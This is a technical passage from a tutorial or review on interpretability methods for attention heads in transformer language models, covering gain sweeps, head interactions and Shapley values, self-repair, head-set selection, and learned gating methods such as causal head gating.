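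In Pythia-1.4B, they looked for heads that directly raise the logit of the memorised answer relative to that of the answer in the prompt, or the reverse. They then multiplied the value vectors of promising heads by a range of numbers, which in this model is the same as scaling the heads' outputs. Using 200 prompts, they chose head 7 in layer 15 as the "memory head" and −0.7 as its gain, then applied this gain to the full set.

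| | Answer from the prompt | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head at −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |

The opposite change was harder to produce. Raising the memory head's gain above 1 increased memorised answers only to about 50 per cent.

A negative gain reverses the head's contribution. Suppose the memory head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Warsaw" and "London", and everything else adds 0.5. Without normalisation or responses from later layers, the results are:

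| Gain | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Warsaw |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Warsaw |
| −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.9 | London |

The model answers "Warsaw" with or without the head. It switches to "London" only when a negative gain makes the head's output promote "London", which never happens in normal operation. This shows that the head's output can control the answer, but not that recalling the capital depends on the head. Negative gains are also a problem for heads with a large constant output, because they move the average output further from its usual value than zero ablation does. If the average is 5, a gain of −0.7 moves it to −3.5.

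Restricting gains to non-negative numbers rules out effects that depend on reversing a head. It also means that, if the score rises steadily with the gain, no allowed gain can lower the score further than a gain of zero, which removes the head. Non-negative gains are therefore less powerful for controlling a model, but better suited to testing what a head contributes in its normal direction. Yu and colleagues report results on the full set only for the gains they selected, so the fall from 43 to 4 per cent does not show how far removal alone would have lowered the figure.

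The form of the answers also changed. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 before the intervention to 57,440 after it, and 92 per cent of the latter went on to give the city from the prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that reversing the head makes the model more likely to copy the prompt. If so, the switch to "London" may come partly from copying a whole sentence rather than from losing access to the memorised fact.

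### Later tests on other prompts

The effect did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many subjects, such as which company developed a product. Yu and colleagues scaled the same heads by the same gains, without further tuning. Both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became less common, and invalid answers became more common. They had found that the memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words, which could explain why scaling it failed on other subjects. But another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals, and its weights were harder to interpret.

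In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the same head can have opposite effects even on questions about one subject. They removed heads from Gemma 2B as it answered questions about capitals. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 when a single sentence stated the false capital, but lowered it by 0.17 when a whole paragraph supported the false capital. Of the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence case, two had the opposite effect in the paragraph case. Labels such as "memory head" therefore depend on the prompts the experimenter used.

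Sweeps on other prompts also led to a different account of what such heads do. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated work by Francesco Ortu and colleagues on two heads in GPT-2 small that favour the correct fact over a false one in the prompt. They multiplied the attention weight on the false answer and left the other weights unchanged. The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts produced the correct fact. The false statement and the sentence to complete have the same structure in the first row and different structures in the second.

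| Sentence structures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Different | 87 | 603 | 2,209 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |

Both curves rise steeply and then collapse. Across nine combinations of sentence structures, the best factor was 10 when the two sentences had the same structure and 5 when they differed. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences create a stronger tendency to copy, which takes a stronger intervention to overcome. Scaling random heads in the same layers by factors up to 10 mostly left the model repeating the false answer, so the rise is specific to the chosen heads. Above 10, scaling random heads could also produce poor answers, so some of the collapse is probably general damage.

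The heads appear to suppress copying from the prompt, whether the copied answer is true or false. The rise could also be explained by heads that recall facts or suppress falsehoods, so Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. Scaling up a head that suppresses falsehoods should not lower the share of correct answers on these prompts, but the share fell steadily as the factor increased. In GPT-2 small it dropped below 90 per cent at a factor of 5 and below 70 per cent at 10.

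### Choosing and reporting the gains

Floro and Benedetto used gains of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which are also a reasonable starting set for a whole head. They include removal (0) and the unmodified model (1), with enough points between them to detect a threshold. A gain of 5 or 10 can show where the curve reverses, but the experimenter should also report how far it pushes the residual stream's length outside its usual range. In the normalisation example, a gain of 10 makes the vector 4.6 times as long as in the unmodified model.

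Estimating the slope at a gain of 1 requires values on both sides. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) estimates slopes for scaled neurons this way and treats them only as local sensitivities. In the normalisation example, the estimate falls further below the true slope of 0.354 as the points move apart. Gains of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.343, gains of 0 and 2 give 0.316, and gains of −1 and 3 give 0.25. The gain of −1 also reverses the head's output.

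The report should give the result at every gain tested, with confidence intervals, for both the target behaviour and a measure of damage. Averaging over prompts can hide the shape of individual curves. If each prompt switches abruptly from a wrong to a right answer at its own threshold, accuracy over many prompts will rise smoothly. If a head helps half the prompts and harms the other half, the average may be flat. Plotting curves for a sample of single prompts reveals both problems. The number of heads scaled is separate from the gain. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* similarly separates how many directions it changes from how strongly it changes them.

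Choosing the best gain on the test data inflates the result, just as choosing the best heads on that data does. Suppose a head has no effect at any of seven gains, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the seven will appear to improve the result by about 1.35 points, and the best of 100 such combinations of head and gain by about 2.5. Using the same prompts at every gain usually makes the errors similar, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

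The gain, like the heads, needs to be chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. Yu and colleagues chose theirs on 200 prompts, a negligible share of the 62,992 they reported on. Li and colleagues tried several factors on each head, kept only heads whose overall effect was in the desired direction for every type of conflict, and set the final factors on validation data. If the experimenter picks the best of seven gains for the chosen heads, each random set of comparison heads should also get the best of seven, because a set tested at only one gain has fewer chances to look effective.

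## Scaling several heads together

Varying one head's gain while every other head's gain stays at 1 can miss what the head does, because its effect may depend on the other heads, as Michel and colleagues' pruning results suggested. Testing for this dependence requires changing several gains in the same run.

### Redundant and jointly needed heads

The smallest such experiment uses two heads and four runs. The tables give invented logit differences, with each head either on (a gain of 1) or off (a gain of 0). Redundant heads do the same work, so the model needs only one of them:

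| Redundant heads | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| A off | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Jointly needed heads are useful only in combination:

| Jointly needed heads | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A off | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one redundant head lowers the score by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. With jointly needed heads, removing either one or both lowers it by 2.5. The interaction term measures how far the separate effects are from adding up:

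interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

Redundant heads: 0.1 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.3

Jointly needed heads: 2.5 + 2.5 − 2.5 = +2.5

The interaction is zero if the two heads work independently. Testing heads one at a time makes redundant heads look unimportant and counts the damage from jointly needed heads twice. Some papers, including *Conditional Co-Ablation*, subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of the interaction.

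The interaction also depends on the gains. Suppose the score of the jointly needed pair is 0.5 + 2.5 × (gain of A) × (gain of B), which matches the table. Halving one gain lowers the score from 3 to 1.75, and halving both lowers it to 1.125. The separate effects are 1.25 each, for a sum of 2.5, and the joint effect is 1.875. The interaction is the difference, 0.625, which is a quarter of its value under full removal. So two heads can look nearly independent when the experimenter weakens them only a little.

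### What the Shapley value hides

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a popular way to give each head a single score. The experimenter removes the heads one after another, records how much the model's performance drops at each step, and averages each head's drop over all possible orders of removal.

| Drop when removing A | Redundant heads | Jointly needed heads |
|---|---|---|
| A removed first | 0.1 | 2.5 |
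| A removed second | 2.4 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Head B gets the same scores by symmetry, so every head in both examples has a Shapley value of 1.25. Shapley values are useful for dividing the joint effect among the heads because they always add up to it, but here they can't show whether the model needs one head or both.

Interaction terms for pairs distinguish the two cases, but they can miss dependence among three heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a function of three binary inputs that equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the result, so several standard pair scores are zero for every pair, although the result depends on all three inputs. Other pair scores are nonzero only because they spread the three-way effect over the pairs.

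### Interactions in GPT-2 small

Aghilar and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Ten heads have only 1,024 on-off combinations, so they ran them all, using mean ablation to turn heads off. For each pair of heads, they recorded the strongest joint need and the strongest redundancy across all settings of the other eight.

One of the ten, an induction head, normally helps the model continue repeated sequences. Four others make later heads attend less to the repeated name, "John". Pairing the induction head with each of these four gave an average joint need of 0.383 logits and almost no redundancy (0.003). The induction head and a head that detects repeated tokens had a redundancy of 0.226 and no joint need, which makes sense if both signal that "John" has occurred before.

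The same experiment shows that testing heads one at a time can miss a head's effect. One of the heads that copy the correct name to the output had an effect of −0.05 logits on its own, but 0.53 in the most favourable combination. The general reason, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that the effect activation patching assigns to one component includes interaction terms, which depend on the state of the other components. In GPT-2 small, these terms hid some components and made others look more important than they were.

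A negative interaction can come from heads that work against each other as well as from redundant heads. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions between groups of heads in GPT-2 small, including the main name-copying heads and "negative" heads that lower the correct name's logit. Under mean ablation, removing the main heads lowered the logit difference by only about 0.304. Removing the negative heads raised it a great deal, but much less if the main heads were already gone, because there was then less evidence for the correct name, and so less for the negative heads to suppress. The change from removing both groups was 1.830 logits below the sum of the separate changes, which is a negative interaction in the formula above. To distinguish opposition from redundancy, the experimenter needs the separate effects as well as the interaction.

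### Three routes to self-repair

Self-repair is when the rest of the model partly makes up for a removed head. It can happen because later heads take over the removed head's function, later layers stop cancelling its output, or the final normalisation enlarges what remains.

The table compares the first two routes, using invented contributions to the correct token's logit.

| | Removed head | Later component | Total |
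|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over: before | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Taking over: after | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cancelling: before | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Cancelling: after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the removed head had contributed 2.0 but the total falls by only 0.6, so the removal test alone can't distinguish them. The drop is small either because a later head replaces most of the lost contribution, or because a later layer was already cancelling most of the head's output in the unmodified model and nothing replaces it.

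### Early measurements

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disrupted one, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. After the replacement, later attention layers often contributed more to the predicted word, and later feed-forward blocks opposed it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

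In 2024, Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, the size of the direct contribution hardly predicted the effect of removing the head.

They traced part of the repair to individual neurons in feed-forward blocks. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the last block made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where self-repair was strongest. An experimenter who finds a compensating neuron on one prompt therefore can't assume it compensates on another.

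### Newer evidence on how heads compensate

*Conditional Co-Ablation* re-examined the name task in GPT-2 small, where Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified three main name-copying heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as one would expect if the heads are redundant.

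To test whether the backups' increased contribution keeps the logit difference up, the study removed the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs, so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups were compensating. Their contribution rose gradually as the study removed more of the main heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components respond to earlier ones all the time and that removing an earlier component only reveals this, so self-repair does not require a backup to switch on. Each of the four models in their true-or-false experiments relies heavily on one or two neurons. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the model's answer.

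Most components responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat until some threshold. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. As the main neurons' signal weakened, 52 components supported the verdict more (or opposed it less) and 16 supported it less. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect also followed a line, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened. These results make a continuous response more plausible than a switch, at least on these two tasks. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for the words they promote or suppress, so the proportions may not hold for components in general.

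Layers also often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. The opposition grew almost linearly with the factor. At 0, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, which looks like self-repair.

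Their experiment scales whole layers, so it doesn't show how strongly a model would counteract one amplified head. It does suggest that the next layer may cancel part of any amplification. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, which calls for caution because many experiments on single heads use GPT-2 small.

Estimates of how much normalisation contributes differ widely. Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5 per cent, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the normalisation divisors and found that the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance. Differences between the interventions may explain much of the disagreement. Zeroing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with its value from a matching statement does not necessarily do so.

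### Separating direct and total effects

To measure self-repair, an experimenter has to separate a head's direct effect on the logits from its total effect. This takes three runs:

1. Run the unmodified model and save the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward blocks, along with the final normalisation divisor.
2. Change the head's gain, but force the later components and the divisor to keep their saved values. The change in the logit is the direct effect.
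3. Change the gain again and let everything respond. The change is now the total effect.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If removing a head directly lowers a logit by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 overall, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a helpful head means later components lowered the logit further.

In a sweep, the direct effect at gain g is (g − 1) times the head's original contribution to the logit. The difference between the total and direct effects shows how later components respond. In the cancelling example, the head contributes 2.0, so doubling its output has a direct effect of +2.0. If the cancellation also doubles, from −1.4 to −2.8, the total effect is only +0.6.

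An experimenter can find out which components matter by holding some fixed and letting the others respond, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. For example, the experimenter can fix only the heads in one layer.

The direct effect leaves out self-repair, but it also leaves out everything else the head does through later components. Early heads often have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because they mainly supply information to later layers. A head's output at an earlier word has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, since only another head can carry the information there. Holding later components fixed also creates combinations of outputs that the model never produces by itself, which matters most when those components normally erase the head's output.

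### An early head that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a small language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. They tracked how much of one layer-0 head's output remained in the residual stream, using the projection ratio:

remaining share = (residual stream · head's term) / |head's term|²

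The share stayed near 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1. It dropped to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased 90.7 per cent of the early head's output.

The six heads' outputs could point opposite to the early head's output by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the input the six heads use to compute their value vectors. The share of the early head's output remaining after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads receiving that output.

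This changes how an experimenter should interpret the effect of scaling the early head. If erasure grows in proportion to the head's output, doubling that output leaves 0.24 of the original amount after layer 2. If the erasing heads don't respond at all, it leaves 1.12. Janiak and colleagues did not try other gains, so the response is unknown, though normalisation makes exact proportionality unlikely. In either case, components that read the residual stream before the erasure receive the doubled output, so they may cause a change in behaviour even if hardly any of the output remains at the final layer.

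The head's direct effect is especially misleading here because it counts the head's full output, most of which the six erasing heads normally cancel. Removing the head while holding those six fixed leaves about −0.9 times its output in the residual stream, because they still subtract the output that is now missing.

Janiak and colleagues showed the consequences with a prompt that ends "either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The early head's direct contribution seemed to raise "bottom" relative to "top". But this contribution stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it can't have come from the prompt. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and measuring total effects as well as direct contributions. Their evidence covers one head in one small model, but the adjacent-layer results suggest that larger models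 also discard some of what earlier layers write.

### Choosing a set of heads

Because heads interact, the heads that matter most individually may not form the set that matters most together. One way to choose a set is ranking, which measures each head alone and takes the top few. Greedy addition starts with the best head, measures each other head together with it, adds the best of those, and repeats with the larger set. Exhaustive pair search tests every pair of heads.

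Suppose there is a third head, C, besides the redundant pair A and B, and removing C always lowers the score by 0.3. The aim is to find the two heads whose removal lowers the score the most.

| Method | Heads chosen | Drop if A and B are redundant | Heads chosen | Drop if A and B are jointly needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | C and A | 0.4 | A and B | 2.5 |
| Greedy addition | C and A | 0.4 | A and C | 2.8 |
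| Every pair | A and B | 2.5 | A and C | 2.8 |

Greedy addition handles jointly needed heads better than ranking does, because it tests B with A already removed, when removing B does no further damage. It still misses the redundant pair, because neither head looks important at the first step. Starting with all heads off and restoring them one at a time detects the redundant heads, since restoring one of them recovers 2.4, but it misses the jointly needed heads because neither recovers anything alone.

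The methods also differ in how many measurements they need. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ranking needs 144, greedy addition of 12 heads needs 1,662, and testing every pair needs 10,296. Testing every set of 12 would need about 10¹⁷.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine ranking and greedy addition. They gave Pythia-410M a prompt with 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They ranked the model's 384 heads by direct contribution to this change and kept 192. They then tested those one at a time, kept 48, and searched greedily for a set of at most 12.

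Their score for a set of heads is the sum of two parts, each with a maximum of 1. The first is the share of the change in preference that disappears when they zero the heads. The second is how closely they can reproduce the change by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts with the other count. The table compares the greedy sets with sets of the same size that they chose by ranking heads on how well each reproduced the change alone.

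| Order of symbols | Heads | Change removed by zeroing the greedy set | Score, greedy | Score, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 1.69 | 1.52 |

Random sets from the same layers removed only 2 to 7 per cent of the change. The greedy sets also scored higher than the ranked ones, but the greedy search optimised both parts of the score and the ranking used only one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from testing heads together.

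In small pools of eight heads, Li and colleagues could compare greedy addition with the best possible set. Greedy addition scored within 0.043 of that set, on a scale with a maximum of 1, even though 17 to 31 per cent of the additions they checked lowered the score. This comparison provides little evidence about heads outside those pools. The earlier steps judge heads individually, so they can discard a redundant head before the greedy search begins.

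*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to look for such heads when the experimenter already knows the main ones. The method measures each remaining head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the redundant pair, B's effect grows from 0.1 to 2.4 once A is removed. On the name task, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The new method was less precise elsewhere, and across twelve tests on four kinds of head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair.

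A successful search doesn't show that only the chosen heads could do the job. Li and colleagues warn that "compactness is neither uniqueness nor global minimality". In their experiment with randomly ordered symbols, two runs of the search selected nine different heads between them, and only five were selected in both. Such differences are likely when heads are redundant, because if two heads do the same work, a search for the smallest set that preserves the behaviour can return either one. Fitted gates can vary between runs for the same reason.

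## Fitting gains for every head at once

Even a greedy search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of heads. Researchers can avoid the search by letting every gain vary continuously and learning all the gains together by gradient descent, the method that also trains a model's weights. This requires learning only one number per head.

At each step, the experimenter runs the model on a few texts with the current gains. The optimiser then moves each gain slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using the slope of the loss with respect to that gain. The weights stay frozen, so each head keeps the same query, key and value matrices.

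The gradient score for pruning also uses these slopes, but only with every gain at 1. Fitting recalculates them after each step. In a redundant pair, the slope for head A is small while head B is open. It grows as B closes, so the optimiser can close one head and keep the other. But gradient descent follows the slope from wherever it starts, so it may not find the best combination of gains.

### Random gates for pruning

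Fitted gates were first used to shrink models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model a gate just before the output projection. They wanted to minimise the translation loss plus a penalty on the number of open gates. That number changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow.

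Their solution was to make the gates random. For each batch of sentences, every gate takes a new value from its own distribution over the range 0 to 1, which gives some probability to exactly 0 and some to exactly 1. The optimiser adjusts the distributions, and the penalty uses the expected number of gates that are not 0:

penalty = λ × sum over heads of (1 − probability that the gate is 0)

If three gates have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being 0, the expected number of open heads is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5. This number changes smoothly with the probabilities.

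Nearly all the gates ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could treat the result as an ordinary model with fewer heads. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model on a standard translation benchmark. On subtitles, a model with four heads lost 0.25 points. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, tended to be the last to be removed.

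Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to keep it from compensating for pruned heads, but the encoder's weights kept training alongside the gates, so the surviving encoder heads could still compensate. The original model may therefore have relied on more than ten encoder heads.

The penalty weight λ also gives poor control over how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. In their method, the user chooses how many heads to keep and training determines which ones. One version leaves the trained weights unchanged, which is necessary for testing what the heads do. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, this version kept accuracy above 70 per cent on a sentence-comparison task, while pruning by Michel and colleagues' gradient scores left accuracy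 below 50 per cent. Learned gates can therefore find better sets of heads than gradient scores, even when the weights don't adapt.

### Signed multipliers for steering

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, froze the whole model and learned gains that could exceed 1 or fall below 0. They scaled whole attention updates and feed-forward outputs rather than single heads, with a separate number α for each layer and token position:

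gain = 1 + β × α

The experimenter sets β, which is the same everywhere. If α is 0.4, a β of 1 gives a gain of 1.4 and a β of −1 gives 0.6. If α is 1.5, a β of −1 gives a gain of −0.5, which reverses the sign of the output.

The optimiser chooses the α values to meet three goals:

- **Effectiveness:** the model should prefer the correct token when β is 1 and a chosen wrong token when β is −1.
- **Faithfulness:** the probabilities of all tokens should stay close to those of the unmodified model.
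- **Minimality:** most α values should be near 0, which the method encourages with a penalty on their absolute sizes.

The minimality penalty pushes gains towards 1, not towards 0 as the pruning penalty does. An α of 0 therefore means that changing a component didn't help enough to outweigh the penalty, and the unmodified model may still need that component.

Stoehr and colleagues compared the multipliers with steering vectors, which can also change the direction of an output. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, scaling one vector per layer and position requires 912 numbers, while adding a vector at each point requires 1,459,200. The two methods had similar trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness on questions about capitals and on the name task. The multipliers usually changed fewer places.

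The multipliers didn't always work as well on new prompts. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, they fell short of the desired preferences by a combined average of 1.57 logits on new prompts with the same wording and 2.66 on prompts with different wording. Steering vectors fell short by 0.12 and 2.16. Stoehr and colleagues also tried computing each multiplier from the vector it scales, which lets the method handle prompts of different lengths.

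### The loss in causal head gating

Causal head gating uses one gate for each head, at all token positions and on all texts. The gates form a matrix G with a row for each layer and a column for each head. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has 32 rows and 32 columns. Nam and colleagues place each gate just before the output projection and fit the matrix by minimising:

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over the texts, x is a prompt, y is the target answer, and P is the probability the gated model assigns to y. The answer can be many tokens long, so the method can use whole worked solutions to mathematics problems. Unlike activation patching, the method doesn't need matched pairs of prompts.

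The second sum runs over the gates. The sigmoid function σ turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and its inverse turns a gate back into z:

G = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

z = σ⁻¹(G) = ln(G / (1 − G))

The optimiser adjusts z, so the gate can't leave the allowed range. The penalty adds a constant push of λ to each z, upwards if λ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The effect of the prediction loss on z depends on the gate's current value, because a small change in z changes the gate by G(1 − G) times as much.

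| z | Gate | G(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A penalty on the gate itself would fade in the same way. At a gate of 0.98, its push would be only 0.02λ, so an unnecessary head could stay open for a long time. Applying the penalty to the inverse sigmoid of the gate keeps the push at λ.

Without a limit, the penalty would keep pushing z forever, so Nam and colleagues clip the inverse sigmoid, which makes it constant beyond a chosen range. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to look for heads that cause confident mistakes. It clips z at −4 and 4, so the penalty stops pushing once the gate reaches 0.98 or 0.02. Because of the clipping, the penalty also can't pull z back if the prediction loss has already moved it beyond the range.

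Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so a gate may stay open only because later layers depend on the constant part of the head's output. Mean-centred scaling would avoid this problem.

### Three heads, three fits

Minimising the prediction loss alone would leave some gates impossible to interpret. If a head has no effect on the task, the loss does not consistently raise or lower its gate, which may stay wherever it started. A gate of 0.9 could then belong to a helpful head or to one that does nothing.

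Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates three times. The first fit uses λ = 0, and the other two start from its result. One of these uses a positive λ, which pushes gates towards 1 and gives the matrix G⁺, and the other uses a negative λ, which pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. Because both start from the same gates, differences between G⁺ and G⁻ should come from the opposite pushes.

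Suppose opening a gate from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction loss by s nats, in a straight line, whatever the other gates are. Gradient descent then moves z in proportion to:

s × G(1 − G) + λ

In an example with three heads, s equals 2, 0 and −2, and λ takes the values 0.1 and −0.1. All gates start at 0.5, and the first fit stops when the helpful head's gate reaches 0.90. For simplicity, the later fits stop when a gate settles or reaches the clip.

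| Head | s | First fit | G⁺ | G⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Harmful | −2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the downward fit, the helpful head's gate settles at 0.95, where 2 × G(1 − G) = 0.1. Closing it further would raise the loss by more than it would lower the penalty. The harmful head's gate settles at 0.05 in the upward fit for the same reason. The neutral head's gate closes in the downward fit and opens in the upward fit.

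The size of λ determines how much a head must help to stay open. G(1 − G) is at most 0.25, so a head with s below 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 can't outweigh the downward push. A head that lowers the loss by 0.3 nats would end at 0.02 in one fit and 0.98 in the other, just like the neutral head. An "irrelevant" head can therefore still affect the loss, but too little to outweigh the push.

Values of λ from different papers aren't directly comparable. Nam and colleagues write their loss with a sum of the penalties on all the gates, while Ren and colleagues average them. With a λ of 0.1 and 1,024 heads, averaging reduces the penalty's push on each gate to about 0.0001, and the smallest effect that can offset it falls from 0.4 to about 0.0004 nats. The two papers also differ in whether they sum or average the prediction loss.

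### Scores and classes

A head's class depends on how its gate responds to the two pushes. A facilitating head's gate stays open when the penalty pushes it closed, so the head's score is G⁻. An interfering head's gate stays closed when the penalty pushes it open, so the head's score is 1 − G⁺. An irrelevant head's gate opens under one push and closes under the other.

Nam and colleagues give the formula for irrelevance as G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) in their table but as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺) in their text. The three example heads show which formula fits the definition.

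| Head | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance, formula in the table | Irrelevance, formula in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Harmful | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The table's formula picks out the neutral head. The text's formula gives all three heads low scores, and would give a high score only to a head whose gate closes when pushed up and opens when pushed down. Facilitation, interference and the table's irrelevance score add up to exactly 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), so the text's formula can instead measure how far their sum exceeds 1. A large excess would indicate a head that fits none of the classes, perhaps because other gates changed between the two fits.

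The class names also differ in later descriptions of the method. Ren and colleagues and the method's software package on PyPI, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, both swap two of the labels.

| Gate when pushed down | Gate when pushed up | Nam and colleagues' table | PyPI, Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating | Facilitating |
| Low | High | Irrelevant | Interfering |
| Low | Low | Interfering | Irrelevant |

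The neutral head in the example has a low gate when pushed down and a high gate when pushed up, which supports the original labels. A user who removes the package's "interfering" heads to improve a model would mostly remove heads that make little difference. The swap matters less for Ren and colleagues' main intervention, which pools the two classes.

The sign of the penalty is also confusing. The package calls the fit that closes gates "positive", while a positive λ opens them in Nam and colleagues' loss. Ren and colleagues also describe their positive setting as closing gates, but the loss they print would open them. Before assigning classes, an experimenter can check the direction by fitting a gate that isn't connected to the model, since only the penalty should move it.

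### Redundant heads and the starting point

The three example heads had fixed effects, but the effect of a redundant head depends on its partner's gate. Suppose the prediction loss contains the term 4 × (1 − A) × (1 − B), where A and B are the gates of two heads. Fully opening either gate reduces this term to zero.

With both gates near 1, closing either costs almost nothing, and the downward push starts to close both. As they close, each becomes more important. The pull of the prediction loss on each head's z is:

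on A: 4 × (1 − A) × (1 − B) × A

on B: 4 × (1 − A) × (1 − B) × B

These differ only in the last factor, so the head with the larger gate gets the stronger pull. Even a small lead grows until one gate stays open and the other closes. With λ at −0.1, the results are:

| Slightly larger gate at the start | A in G⁻ | B in G⁻ | Class of A | Class of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
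| B | 0.02 | 0.97 | Irrelevant | Facilitating |

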